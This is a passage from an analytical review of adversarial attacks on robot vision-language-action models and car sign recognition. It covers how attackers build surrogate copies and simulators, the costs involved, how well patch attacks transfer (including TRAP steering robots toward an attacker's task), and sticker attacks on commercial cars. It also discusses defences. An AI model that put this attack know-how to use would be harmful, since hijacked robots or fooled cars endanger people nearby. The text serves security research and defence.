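Buying the same hardware doesn't reproduce the victim's robot, though. Zhou and colleagues note that laboratories struggle to match each other's set-ups even with identical robots and objects, because models are sensitive to lighting and camera angles. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, found that models depended strongly on the exact position of the wrist camera. In *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues tested a real arm and changed the height of the table by a few centimetres, and the success rate fell from about 65% to about 10%.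 A copy with the wrong table height could therefore mislead an attacker badly, although they would probably notice the robot failing even without an attack.

### Physics simulators

A physics simulator calculates how the arm and the objects move and draws what the cameras would record. Majumdar and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that setting up an accurate one for a new environment could take months. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) cut this to less than 20 minutes of human effort and about an hour in total. Its software turns a video of two to five minutes into a three-dimensional scene, and a separate image-to-3D model supplies the objects. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole process from a single video, taking about five minutes to process each object.

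To copy the victim's surroundings in this way, an attacker has to film them. PolaRiS requires someone to place a printed calibration board in the scene and then move a camera slowly around the scene, which an owner might well notice. SimFoundry needs only an ordinary video.

Simulated results can be badly wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested six models on real robots and in SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates real test scenes. The table gives the number of successes in 50 trials for three of the models, with the real result first.

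| Task | OpenVLA | Open π₀ | MiniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 / 32 | 24 / 34 | 32 / 30 |
| Close the drawer | 46 / 2 | 45 / 24 | 49 / 23 |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 1 / 1 | 7 / 45 | 38 / 10 |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 0 / 0 | 47 / 6 | 0 / 2 |

On the basket task, MiniVLA was by far the best model in reality, but Open π₀ was by far the best in simulation. An attacker who relied on SIMPLER would also have concluded that OpenVLA could hardly ever close a drawer, and might have attributed failures to an attack when the simulator caused them.

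Researchers usually summarise such comparisons with the correlation r between real and simulated success rates. An r of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and an r of 0 means they have no linear relationship. Across all six models, Zhou and colleagues' counts give an r of about 0.94 for opening the drawer but only 0.13 for the basket task.

Newer simulators do better. Jain and colleagues tested models in six real scenes and in replicas of them built in the simulator PolaRiS. The average correlation (r) between real and simulated results was 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. PolaRiS couldn't rank the models reliably until every model had been briefly fine-tuned on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Ranawaka and colleagues report an average r of 0.911 across seven tasks for another simulator without such fine-tuning. Under the same conditions, the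 r for PolaRiS was more than 0.59 lower, which is consistent with what Jain and colleagues found before fine-tuning.

That fine-tuning is awkward for an attacker because it changes the model, so an attack that works on the fine-tuned version still has to carry over to the original. Jain and colleagues also traced most of the remaining error to differences in how the scene looked, such as missing shadows between objects. A person could overlook these differences, but an adversarial patch depends on how the model responds to small visual details.

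The older LIBERO benchmark, on which Han and colleagues tested DURA, predicts performance on real robots less well. Nearly all the models that Jain and colleagues tested succeeded on 90% to 95% of LIBERO's tasks after fine-tuning on it, even though some performed well on real robots and others poorly.

### Learned video simulators

A learned video simulator uses a video generator instead of a physics engine. It takes recent camera images and the robot's next movements and produces the images that should follow. The VLA model outputs further movements based on those images, and the cycle repeats.

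*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a trained simulator to test eight models that already had scores on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots. The simulated scores correlated with the real ones at 0.989. The test ran 4,186 rollouts of 30 seconds each and took about 100 hours on one data-centre graphics processor (GPU), or 86 seconds of computing per rollout. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that is about seven cents per rollout, excluding the cost of training the simulator.

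At this rate, DURA's search, with one full rollout per query, would take about 4,900 GPU-hours and cost roughly $15,000. The search would take 410 days on one real station, but an attacker who rented 100 GPUs could finish it in about two days.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of r = 0.983 for six models over 540 evaluations, but the simulator in that test received each model's sequence of actions and had to predict only the outcome. An attacker also needs to know how the model would react to altered images. Simulators also vary in quality. Jain and colleagues found that the openly available Ctrl-World often generated false events when the gripper touched an object, and that it ranked the models wrongly.

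Even a simulator that ranks models correctly can get their success rates wrong. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that two video simulators made tasks too easy, and *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found slightly inflated scores. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) compared Google DeepMind's simulator with more than 1,600 real trials and found that it ranked eight versions of a robot model accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. An attack tested in a simulator like this could look stronger than it is, because the simulated robot would fail too often even without the attack.

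Most of these studies compare different models under similar conditions, whereas an attacker wants to know how one model responds to different conditions. Choromanski and colleagues also tested the latter, using an image editor to add coloured cloths, soft toys and unfamiliar objects to the starting images and then recreating the edited scenes with real props. For their best model, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, though across only four kinds of change.

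The same method exposed dangerous behaviour. In one generated video, the robot hurried to grab a block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still inside. The real robot did the same when the researchers recreated the scenes. This is good evidence that a simulator can reveal real weaknesses, but the simulated runs lasted only eight seconds, and the simulator sometimes made objects appear from nowhere.

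Adversarial searches are especially likely to encounter simulator errors. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator may evaluate a model inaccurately when the model enters unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. An attack search keeps whatever makes the simulated robot fail, so some of the failures it finds will be caused by the simulator.

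### Forecasting failures from edited images

Majumdar and colleagues showed that some failures can be forecast without simulating any movement. Their method starts with ordinary images from the beginning of a robot's task. An image editor changes one condition, such as the lighting or the colour of the table, and a vision-language model discards poor edits. The robot's own model then converts each edited image o into a list of numbers φ(o), its internal summary of the scene. The method compares this summary with those of the k most similar ordinary images:

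s(o) = (1 / k) × Σ [1 − cos(φ(o), φ(oᵢ))]

A high score s means that the model represents the edited scene very differently from anything familiar. The method counts an image as unusual if its score exceeds a threshold, which the researchers choose so that the share of ordinary images above it matches the robot's normal failure rate. The forecast is then simple:

predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited images above the threshold

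The researchers checked the forecasts with more than 500 trials on a real robot arm, covering 12 changed conditions and two models. The average error was 10 percentage points for one model and 19 for the other. They describe this as roughly the noise to expect from about 20 trials per condition. Chance alone would then produce an average error of about nine points at most, so the description is fair for the first model but understates the second model's error.

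The forecasts ranked the conditions fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7. For example, they correctly predicted that one model would cope with a person standing near the table but not with a change in the table's height.

To use this method, an outsider would need the model's internal summaries and a supply of images from its normal surroundings. Someone who has downloaded the victim's model and seen the robot's workplace might have both. But the method can't detect changes that the camera doesn't show, such as a heavier object. It also predicts only how often the robot will fail, so it would be little help in making a robot do something specific.

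### Searching for bad conditions

Patches with designed textures take many queries because the attacker has to choose the colour of thousands of pixels. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) searched over far fewer values: the rotation of an object (three numbers), the position, size and brightness of a light (four numbers), or the position of an ordinary picture on the table (two numbers).

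The search algorithm, CMA-ES, draws 10 random settings, tests them, and shifts the next draw towards those that worked best. It repeats this up to 50 times. A setting scores well if it pushes the robot's actions away from what they would usually be, and gets a large bonus if the task fails. The search uses no gradients and ran on a single GPU.

The table gives average failure rates on LIBERO. Without any changes, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the tasks and π₀.₅ failed 4.0%.

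| What changed | OpenVLA, random settings | OpenVLA, after search | π₀.₅, random settings | π₀.₅, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object rotation | 56.0% | 83.0% | 35.0% | 86.0% |
| Lighting | 38.0% | 63.0% | 5.0% | 12.0% |
| Picture position | 33.0% | 71.0% | 12.0% | 46.0% |

The comparison with random settings makes these results more convincing. A randomly placed picture raised OpenVLA's failure rate by about ten points, and the search added another 38. The rotation results are harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues allowed every orientation, including a knocked-over cup, and some objects are harder to pick up when lying on their side.

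Because the bonus depends on whether the task fails, each setting needs at least one rollout, so a full search takes about 500 rollouts. Zhou and colleagues' station could run that many in a day. Physical search is therefore too slow for attacks like DURA, but not for every attack. Someone would still have to move the picture or the lamp between rollouts, and 500 rollouts on a victim's robot would be hard to hide.

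The settings also have to be fairly exact. On one set of tasks, pictures placed according to the search made π₀.₅ fail 75% of the time. When Liu and colleagues spread the positions ten times as widely, the failure rate fell to 17%, the same as with random placement. An attack tuned this finely on a copy could fail if the victim's table or camera were in a slightly different place.

### When a copy pays for itself

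A copy replaces a cost for every query on the victim's robot with a fixed cost and a risk that the finished attack won't carry over. Suppose an attack takes N trials to develop, and each trial on a victim's robot costs c in time and risk. Developing the attack there costs Nc per robot. With a copy, the attacker pays a fixed cost F, a smaller cost m for each trial, and a further cost a for each attempt on a victim's robot. If the attack works on a share t of K robots, the copy is cheaper per successful attack when

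K > (F + Nm) / (tNc − a)

If tNc is no larger than a, the copy never pays for itself.

Consider a search of 500 trials, like Eva-VLA's. Suppose a private station costs $5,000, based on an arm priced at just under $3,500, and each trial on it costs $1. The other prices are invented: $20 for each trial on the victim's robot and $100 for each final attempt. Searching on the victim's robot would then cost $10,000.

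| Share of robots on which the attack works | Robots needed for the copy to be cheaper |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 7 |
| 5% | 14 |
| 1% | Never cheaper |

This comparison favours the search on the victim's robot because it leaves out the chance that someone interrupts the search. If each trial had just a 1% chance of being noticed, the attacker would have a 0.7% chance of completing all 500 unnoticed.

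If 100 robots run the same model in similar surroundings and the attack works on half of them, the attacker spends $15,500 in total, or $310 per success. The results would probably be correlated because the robots are so alike. If the first attempt worked, the attack would probably work on many of the other robots too.

If each site fine-tunes its own model and the success rate falls to 5%, the same spending produces only five successes, at $3,100 each, and 95 failed attempts, any of which might alert someone. The attacker could instead adapt the copy to each site. Suppose that this restores the 50% success rate, and that each site requires $1,000 for gathering images and fine-tuning, plus $500 for repeating the 500 trials on the adapted copy. Including the station and the final attempts, the total would be $165,000, or $3,300 per success. In this example, custom fine-tuning makes each success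 about ten times as expensive whether or not the attacker adapts the copy, but still much cheaper than a separate search on every robot.

If the copy is a downloaded model on a computer the attacker already owns, F and m are close to zero. The copy is then cheaper even against a single robot, as long as the attack has more than a 1% chance of also working on the robot. The high cost of physical queries would therefore protect that robot only if attacks prepared on the model almost never worked on it.

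## Whether attacks transfer from one robot model to another

An attacker who prepares a patch on a downloaded model needs it to also work on a target model they have never queried. In simulated tests, whether it does depends mainly on how closely the two models are related. Patches often keep working on fine-tuned versions of the model they came from. On models with a different design, most do little more damage than a harmless patch. The main exception is a recent attack called VLA-Hijack, which worked well on one unrelated design and poorly on another.

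### What robot models have in common

Training a VLA model from scratch is expensive, so many developers download a public one and fine-tune it. Huang, Zhu and colleagues point out in *TRAP* (2026) that an attacker can therefore develop an attack on the public model and use it against the developer's private one.

Models from different teams may still share parts. Many VLA models process images with ready-made encoders such as DINOv2 and SigLIP, and OpenVLA uses both. If a patch badly distorts an encoder's output, any robot with the same encoder receives distorted information.

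Models can also learn similar features, the lists of numbers that an encoder produces from an image. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, gave two VLA models the same images and tried to predict one model's features from the other's with a single linear formula. It accounted for about 65% of the variation. They write the relationship as

f(x) = f̂(x)A + e(x)

where f̂(x) and f(x) are the surrogate's and the victim's features for image x, A is a fixed matrix, and e(x) is whatever the formula misses. If a patch shifts the surrogate's features by Δz, the shift Δg in the victim's features satisfies

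‖Δg‖ ≥ σₘᵢₙ × ‖Δz‖ − ε

where σₘᵢₙ is the smallest factor by which A can scale a shift, and ε is the most that the patch can change e(x). A large enough shift on the surrogate therefore guarantees some shift on the victim, unless σₘᵢₙ is close to zero. The evidence that it isn't is thin. Lu and colleagues report very high correlations for the directions in which the two models agree most, but σₘᵢₙ depends on the direction in which A shrinks a shift most. A shift in the features also doesn't have to change the robot's movements.

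The paper's experiments support the idea better than the formula does. Removing the part of the attack that shifts features lowered the failure rate on a related model from 38.5% to 14.3%. Removing either the part that targets the model's attention or the part that targets the instruction's meaning changed the rate by two percentage points or less.

Robot models probably share a strong response to robot arms. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, noticed that patches from several attacks looked a little like robot arms, although the attacks weren't designed to produce that resemblance. They suggest that the encoders have overfitted to the appearance of arms, because robot datasets are fairly small and an arm takes up much of nearly every picture. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, argue that a VLA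 model has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, so a false arm would disrupt every later step.

Wang, Xu and Li (2026) tested this explanation in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. They added a penalty for disturbing the features of the real arm to UADA, an earlier attack that pushes OpenVLA's predicted movements as far as possible from the correct ones. As they increased the penalty, the attack weakened until it did about as much damage as random noise. This is good evidence that the disturbance matters, though they tested only one attack on one set of tasks.

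Researchers disagree about whether a patch should look like an arm. Lu and colleagues treat the resemblance as a sign of overfitting to the surrogate and say that their own patch avoids it, while Fu and colleagues deliberately strengthen the resemblance. Measurements by Wang, Xu and Li partly resolve the disagreement by showing that Lu and colleagues' patch also produced arm-like features inside the model. Apparently, a patch can have this effect without looking like an arm to a person.

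### Where the differences get in the way

VLA models output movement in very different ways. OpenVLA picks action tokens, whereas π₀ starts with random noise and refines it into a smooth sequence of movements. UADA optimizes its patches using gradients traced back from OpenVLA's action tokens, so the patches can depend on details of the output stage that other models lack.

Fu and colleagues made a UADA patch using one fine-tuned version of OpenVLA and tried it on other models in LIBERO. Three other versions of OpenVLA failed 96.2% of their tasks on average. UniVLA, which represents movements in a code it learned partly from videos, failed 18.4%, and CronusVLA, which considers several images at a time and outputs continuous movements, failed 12.7%. With patches of random noise, UniVLA failed 6.9% of its tasks and CronusVLA failed 9.6%.

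The number of cameras may matter too. OpenVLA uses a single camera, but π₀ and OpenVLA-OFT, a faster descendant of OpenVLA, also use a camera on the robot's wrist. A patch that disrupts one camera's view may not appear in the other's.

Wang and colleagues, who developed UADA, ran an early transfer test. They made eight patches using OpenVLA, four from simulated data and four from real recordings, and pasted them into the top-left corner of the images given to another model, LLaRA. The tasks came from VIMA, a simulated benchmark with four levels of difficulty. The table shows LLaRA's failure rates.

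| Difficulty | No patch | Least effective patch | Most effective patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 10.0% | 12.7% | 16.3% |
| Level 2 | 11.9% | 16.5% | 27.2% |
| Level 3 | 20.8% | 26.2% | 29.2% |
| Level 4 | 66.2% | 67.5% | 76.4% |

Averaged over the four levels, each patch raised the failure rate by 5 to 10 percentage points. Wang and colleagues didn't test a harmless patch on LLaRA, and a harmless patch can have an effect this large. On OpenVLA in LIBERO, random-noise patches raised the failure rate by about 5 points in figures that Lu and colleagues report and by 21 points in Xu and colleagues' tests. The LLaRA results are therefore weak evidence that anything specific to the attack transferred.

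### Transfer to OpenVLA's descendants

Lu and colleagues' attack, UPA-RFAS, targets the model's features instead of the robot's movements. It pushes the features of a patched image away from those of the original, draws the model's attention to the patch, and makes the patch's features conflict with the instruction. While improving the patch, it also adds faint noise to each training image to counteract the patch's effect. This imitates a more robust surrogate without having to train one.

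The two surrogates were a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO's Long tasks and the original OpenVLA with recordings of real robots. All the tests in the table took place in LIBERO, including those the paper labels "physical". Each figure is a failure rate over 400 rollouts, and "best older attack" is the most damaging of six versions of Wang and colleagues' attacks.

| Victim | No patch | Best older attack, simulated data | UPA-RFAS, simulated data | Best older attack, real data | UPA-RFAS, real data |
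|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 1.8% | 58.8% | 94.3% | 35.0% | 59.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 3.0% | 39.3% | 56.5% | 15.5% | 38.5% |
| π₀ | 8.0% | 11.5% | 14.0% | 11.0% | 16.5% |

The 94.3% is impressive, but the victim model was derived directly from the surrogate. Lu and colleagues report no results for a harmless patch on these victims. In Xu and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT failed 14.3% of tasks with random patches and 2.8% without a patch. A similar effect here could explain only a small part of the largest figures, but much more of the smallest.

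Much of the success also seems to come from matching the surrogate to the victim's tasks. The surrogate trained on simulated data had learned the Long tasks, and the OpenVLA-OFT model for those tasks failed 97% of them under UPA-RFAS. Four of the six older attacks also caused failure rates of 96% or 97% on those tasks. On the other three suites, UPA-RFAS caused an average failure rate of 43%.

Patch size also matters. With the real-data surrogate and one OpenVLA-OFT model per suite, the failure rate rose from 20.3% for a patch covering 3% of the image to 79.3% for one covering 10%. The standard size was 5%. A larger patch gives the attacker more pixels to change, but it also hides more of the scene. Testing a harmless patch of each size would have shown how much of the increase came from hiding the scene.

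Xu and colleagues did include such a comparison. Their attack, EDPA, also distorts features and needs only the encoders' weights. In the main tests, the attacker had the victim's own encoders, and every version of OpenVLA failed 100% of its tasks. In a separate test, the attacker had only the public base model that the victim's developers had started from. The table shows average failure rates.

| Victim | No patch | Random patch | EDPA patch made on the base model | EDPA patch made on the victim |
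|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 75.1% | 100.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 29.8% | 64.8% |
| π₀ | 14.7% | 19.4% | 23.9% | 46.1% |

By the calculation used earlier for DURA, the base-model patches made OpenVLA fail about 53% of the tasks it would have completed with a random patch in view, compared with only 18% for OpenVLA-OFT and 6% for π₀. Fine-tuning therefore gave π₀ considerable protection even though the attacker had its base model. However, fine-tuning was not designed as a defence, and it protected OpenVLA much less.

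Changing the tasks weakened the attacks less than changing the model's weights did. When Xu and colleagues made EDPA patches on LIBERO's Spatial tasks and used them on the other three suites, OpenVLA still failed every task. π₀'s average failure rate was 48.3%, close to the 51.5% for patches made on the same suites. OpenVLA-OFT's rate fell further, from 73.2% with same-suite patches to 55.1% with the Spatial ones.

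### VLA-Hijack's 12 victims

VLA-Hijack tries to replace the robot's arm in the model's internal picture of the scene. The attack minimises

L = L_suppress + λ × L_inject

where λ sets the balance between the two goals. L_suppress falls as the features of the patched image become less like those of the original, and it gives most weight to the areas where the encoder concentrates, usually around the arm. L_inject falls as the patch's own features become more like a robot arm's. Every few steps, the attack switches between matching words such as "claw" and matching the features of a real arm. Nothing in the formula refers to the model's movements.

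Fu and colleagues made a patch using the original OpenVLA and recordings of real robots, then tested it in LIBERO on 12 models, with 500 rollouts per model. The average failure rate was 63.68%. The 12 models cover only three architectures, including OpenVLA itself, with one version of each architecture for each of LIBERO's four suites. The table shows the architectures separately.

| Victims | No patch | Random noise | Picture of an arm | Best older attack | VLA-Hijack |
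|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (4 versions) | 25.6% | 31.9% | 50.1% | 40.5% | 99.8% |
| UniVLA (4 versions) | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 73.5% |
| CronusVLA (4 versions) | 8.3% | 9.6% | 10.0% | 12.2% | 17.8% |
| UniVLA and CronusVLA together | 6.7% | 8.2% | 10.2% | 11.3% | 45.7% |

The cross-architecture average is thus 45.7%, but it combines two very different results. VLA-Hijack clearly transferred to UniVLA, though unevenly. The UniVLA version for Object tasks failed every time, while the one for Goal tasks failed only 17.8% of the time. On CronusVLA, the failure rate was about eight percentage points higher with the patch than with random noise.

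Patches made on UniVLA showed the same pattern. Depending on which version of UniVLA served as the surrogate, they made OpenVLA fail 78% to 96% of its tasks and CronusVLA fail 14% to 19%. CronusVLA's resistance is therefore not limited to patches made on OpenVLA. CronusVLA may be harder to attack even for someone with a copy of it, but Fu and colleagues didn't test this, since they used only OpenVLA and UniVLA as surrogates. They chose the three architectures for their different ways of representing movement, so it's unclear how much of their image processing is the same.

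VLA-Hijack's lead over older attacks may be smaller than it looks, at least on OpenVLA. In Fu and colleagues' tests, UADA patches made from real recordings raised OpenVLA's failure rate to only about 36%, compared with 31.9% for random noise. Lu and colleagues list a failure rate of 100% for one version of the same attack under what appear to be the same conditions. One possible reason for the difference is that Fu and colleagues ran the attacks for 500 steps, while Wang and colleagues originally used 2,000. VLA-Hijack's own failure rates don't depend on how the older attacks were run.

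### What happened when other teams tried the attacks

Han and colleagues compared DURA with the transfer patch UPA-RFAS on π₀-FAST, a relative of π₀ that represents its movements as tokens. The robot failed 26.0% of tasks with UPA-RFAS in view, 20.8% with a harmless patch and 14.5% with no patch. On the Long tasks, the failure rates with UPA-RFAS (42.0%) and the harmless patch (41.4%) were almost the same. Overall, UPA-RFAS caused the robot to fail about 7% of the tasks that it would have completed with a harmless patch.

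Most of the gap between this result and 94.3% probably comes from the choice of victim model. Lu and colleagues got their best result on a descendant of OpenVLA. On π₀, their patches raised the failure rate by only 6 to 8.5 points over no patch, compared with 11.5 points in Han and colleagues' test. The retest is therefore consistent with the original finding that UPA-RFAS has little effect on the π₀ family. Han and colleagues also tested a harmless patch, which the original study had not done, and it accounted for more than half of the 11.5-point rise.

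The comparison is also less certain because Han and colleagues don't say which surrogate they used. The poor result would count more heavily against UPA-RFAS if the patch was made on a close relative of π₀-FAST than if it was made on OpenVLA and had to transfer to a different architecture. They also list UPA-RFAS among attacks that aim for a particular movement, although the original has no such aim. This shouldn't matter if they ran it unchanged, since they counted any failed task as a success for the attack. If they adapted it to pursue a target, the change may have weakened it. DURA scored much higher in the same test, but its score doesn't show how well attacks transfer because DURA could query the victim.

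In November 2026, Wang, Xu and Li published a second retest as part of their work on a defence. They made all the patches on LIBERO's Spatial tasks and used them on all four suites. The patches for π₀ appear to come from π₀ itself, so this tests transfer between tasks, not architectures. The researchers also tried a "phantom robot", an image of a second robot arm added to the scene, which takes no optimisation. The table shows how often π₀ failed, with 100 rollouts per suite.

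| Attack | Spatial tasks | Average of the other three suites |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 9.0% |
| EDPA | 28% | 15.3% |
| UPA-RFAS | 47% | 16.0% |
| Phantom robot | 41% | 59.3% |
| VLA-Hijack | 88% | 75.7% |

UPA-RFAS and EDPA were weak against π₀ here even though the attacker apparently had the model. Earlier patches that did little to π₀ may therefore have failed because the attack methods are weak against it, rather than because the patches were made on another model. If so, choosing a better surrogate would help an attacker little.

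EDPA also did much worse than in the original paper, where patches from the Spatial tasks made π₀ fail 48.3% of the tasks in the other three suites. Xu and colleagues placed a separate patch in each of π₀'s two camera views, which may explain part of the difference. Few attackers could do this with a real robot, because the wrist camera's view changes whenever the arm moves.

VLA-Hijack did well in the retest, which confirms that it can disrupt an architecture Fu and colleagues hadn't tried but doesn't confirm their result for transfer from OpenVLA to UniVLA. The phantom robot may be more worrying, because it needs no surrogate model. On OpenVLA it caused failure in 96% of rollouts, compared with 50.1% for Fu and colleagues' picture of an arm. Their picture was hardly better than random noise on UniVLA and CronusVLA, so the details of the image evidently matter.

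Defenders can also use the common reliance on arm-like features to detect patches. A robot measures its joint angles with sensors that a patch can't affect. The defence uses these angles to calculate where the arm should appear in the image, compares this with where the model's features place it, and masks suspicious areas if the two disagree. With this defence, π₀'s average failure rate under VLA-Hijack fell from 78.8% to 10.8%, close to the 8% without an attack. A version of UADA designed with full knowledge of the detector could avoid detection only by losing most of its effect. The researchers acknowledge that a patch could change how the model perceives an object without affecting how it perceives the arm. Such a patch would probably be specific to one task, and so less likely to transfer.

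### Making a robot fail and making it obey

UPA-RFAS, EDPA and VLA-Hijack are all designed to disrupt the robot, and any failed task counts as a successful attack in their results. Making a robot take a specific action chosen by the attacker is harder, and there is much less evidence that such attacks transfer.

The best evidence comes from TRAP, an attack by Huang and colleagues on VLA models that produce an intermediate plan before they move. MolmoAct's plan includes a path through the image, GraspVLA's includes a box around the object to pick up, and InstructVLA's is a list of subtasks in words. TRAP adjusts a patch so that the model produces the attacker's plan and the matching movements. In one example, the user asks for an orange and the robot reaches for a can of Coke.

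An attack counts as successful only if the robot completes the attacker's task. Huang and colleagues tested each task in 175 simulated rollouts, with 35 arrangements of the objects. With full access to the model, TRAP succeeded in 48.1% of rollouts on MolmoAct, 33.7% on InstructVLA and 75.8% on GraspVLA. Random-noise patches succeeded in 1.0%, 3.4% and 0.3%, respectively. These low baselines make steering results easier to interpret than failure rates, because a robot rarely completes a particular wrong task by accident.

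The researchers then tried the patches on close relatives of two of the models. For MolmoAct, they moved from a fine-tuned version to the pretrained one. For InstructVLA, they moved from a version without information about the robot's own position to one that has it. They also scored each of the robot's paths by comparing its similarity to the attacker's path, a, with its similarity to the path for the user's task, u:

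score = (a − u) / (a + u)

A positive score means the robot moved more as the attacker wanted, and a negative score means it moved more as the user wanted.

| Model | Success on the surrogate | Success on the related version | Score on the surrogate | Score on the related version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct | 48.1% | 18.4% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| InstructVLA | 33.1% | 9.2% | 0.16 | −0.17 |

The attack lost roughly 60% to 70% of its success when moved between two versions of the same model. Some control still transferred, because both success rates after the move were well above those for random noise on the original versions. Huang and colleagues leave transfer between different architectures to future work. UPA-RFAS and VLA-Hijack don't show whether this control would transfer either, because neither is designed to make the robot take a specific action chosen by the attacker.

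A success rate of 9.2% could still be enough for a patient attacker. If attempts were independent, one success would take about 11 attempts on average. The failed attempts might also attract little attention, since InstructVLA's paths were on average closer to the user's task than to the attacker's.

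## Whether attacks transfer to physical machines and commercial products

Most transfer tests so far have been in simulation. On physical machines, results range from no effect to success on every attempt, and success rates on research models have predicted them poorly. Attacks on traffic-sign recognition that worked about half the time on research models had no effect in 28 of 30 tests on commercial cars, but worked every time in the other two. Printed patterns have also crashed consumer drones and made laboratory robot arms fail their tasks.

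### What changes between an image file and a machine

A printer can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, and it may lose some of the patch's fine detail. The robot's camera views the printed patch at an angle, from a changing distance and in light the attacker doesn't control. Movement can blur the image, and the gripper may cover part of the patch.

Other software also processes the model's output before it reaches the motors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) notes that an attack can make a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time without changing what the car does, once tracking, planning and control are included. Lu and colleagues suggest that motion smoothing and mechanical redundancy can partly make up for bad decisions on a real robot. A wrong movement also changes what the camera sees next, which may help the attacker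 by bringing the patch closer or hurt the attacker by pushing it out of view.

Attackers prepare for the visual changes with a method called expectation over transformation. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, describe it as choosing an altered image x′ that minimises

E[L(t(x′), y)] while keeping E[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε

where x is the original image, t is a random change such as tilting, dimming or shrinking, and E is the average over all such changes. L measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's chosen label y, and d measures how different the two images look. In practice, the computer averages over a small batch of random changes at each step. Morgulis and colleagues drew 32 new ones each time, so a run of 3,000 steps would cover 96,000 versions of the sign without a single physical trial.

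A drawback of this averaging is that the alterations have to be fairly strong to survive resizing and printing. It also prepares the pattern only for changes the attacker thought to include, and an attacker can't include the effects of a car's tracking software without knowing how it works.

### The 2019 attack on a real car

Morgulis and colleagues wanted to make a production car misread speed-limit signs. They couldn't test patterns on it while it was parked, because its sign reader worked only when the car was moving. Instead, they showed about 1,500 altered signs on a television and photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away, up to 45 degrees to either side. They then tested the photographs on a second classifier, which they hadn't used to make the signs.

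Each sign's score was the share of camera positions from which this classifier misread it, counting only positions from which the classifier read the original sign correctly. About 100 signs scored above 0.9. The researchers chose some of these by hand, printed them at full size and drove past them on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and these did so on almost every lap.

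The 40% applies only to signs that had passed the screening. If the researchers had printed all 100 high-scoring signs and 40% had worked, that would be less than 3% of the original 1,500. The 40% also includes signs that froze the car's sign reader for about a minute. The experiment showed that an attack prepared on other models could work on a commercial product, but it involved only one car, which is now at least seven years old.

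### Thirty combinations on four newer cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which appeared in 2025 at NDSS, a computer-security conference. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024 and tested hiding attacks, which use stickers to stop a car from recognising a real sign.

The researchers recreated three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and prepared each on two public object detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six versions of the stickers. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs and one recognised both, so there were five pairs of car and sign, and 30 combinations with the stickers. The researchers drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure in afternoon sun.

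| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The cars recognised the unaltered signs on every pass. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car, each three times out of three. FTE had the best record on research models and had fooled a commercial car when its developers tested it, but it never worked in these tests.

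Flaws in the recreated attacks are an unlikely explanation. None of the original code was public, but on the models from the original papers, the recreated RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of the published success rates, and the recreated SIB did better than the original.

The two averages measure slightly different things, however. The original papers mostly counted the share of video frames in which an attack worked, while Wang and colleagues counted whole passes. Three passes are also too few to judge any single combination, since an attack that worked on 60% of passes would fail three in a row about 6% of the time. The evidence for a low overall rate is much stronger, because the 28 unsuccessful combinations failed on all 84 passes.

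The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it counts every car sold by five brands, and the researchers tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars kept detected signs in memory. To check, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, took it away, waited 20 to 60 seconds and drove past the spot. On every trial, three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Object tracking typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

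With such a memory, a car that recognises a sign even once will display it. A hiding attack must therefore work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas a false sign has to fool the car only once. Suppose there are n such moments, and the attack works at each with probability p. If the moments are independent, the chances of success are

hiding a real sign: pⁿ

showing a false sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

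Over five moments, a hiding attack that works 80% of the time at each moment has a 33% chance of hiding the sign throughout. A false sign that works 20% of the time at each moment has a 67% chance of being remembered.

In practice the five moments aren't independent, because images taken a metre apart are almost the same. If an attack always either succeeded at all five moments or failed at all five, both chances would be p. The formulas therefore probably underestimate the chance of hiding a sign and overestimate the chance of creating a false one.

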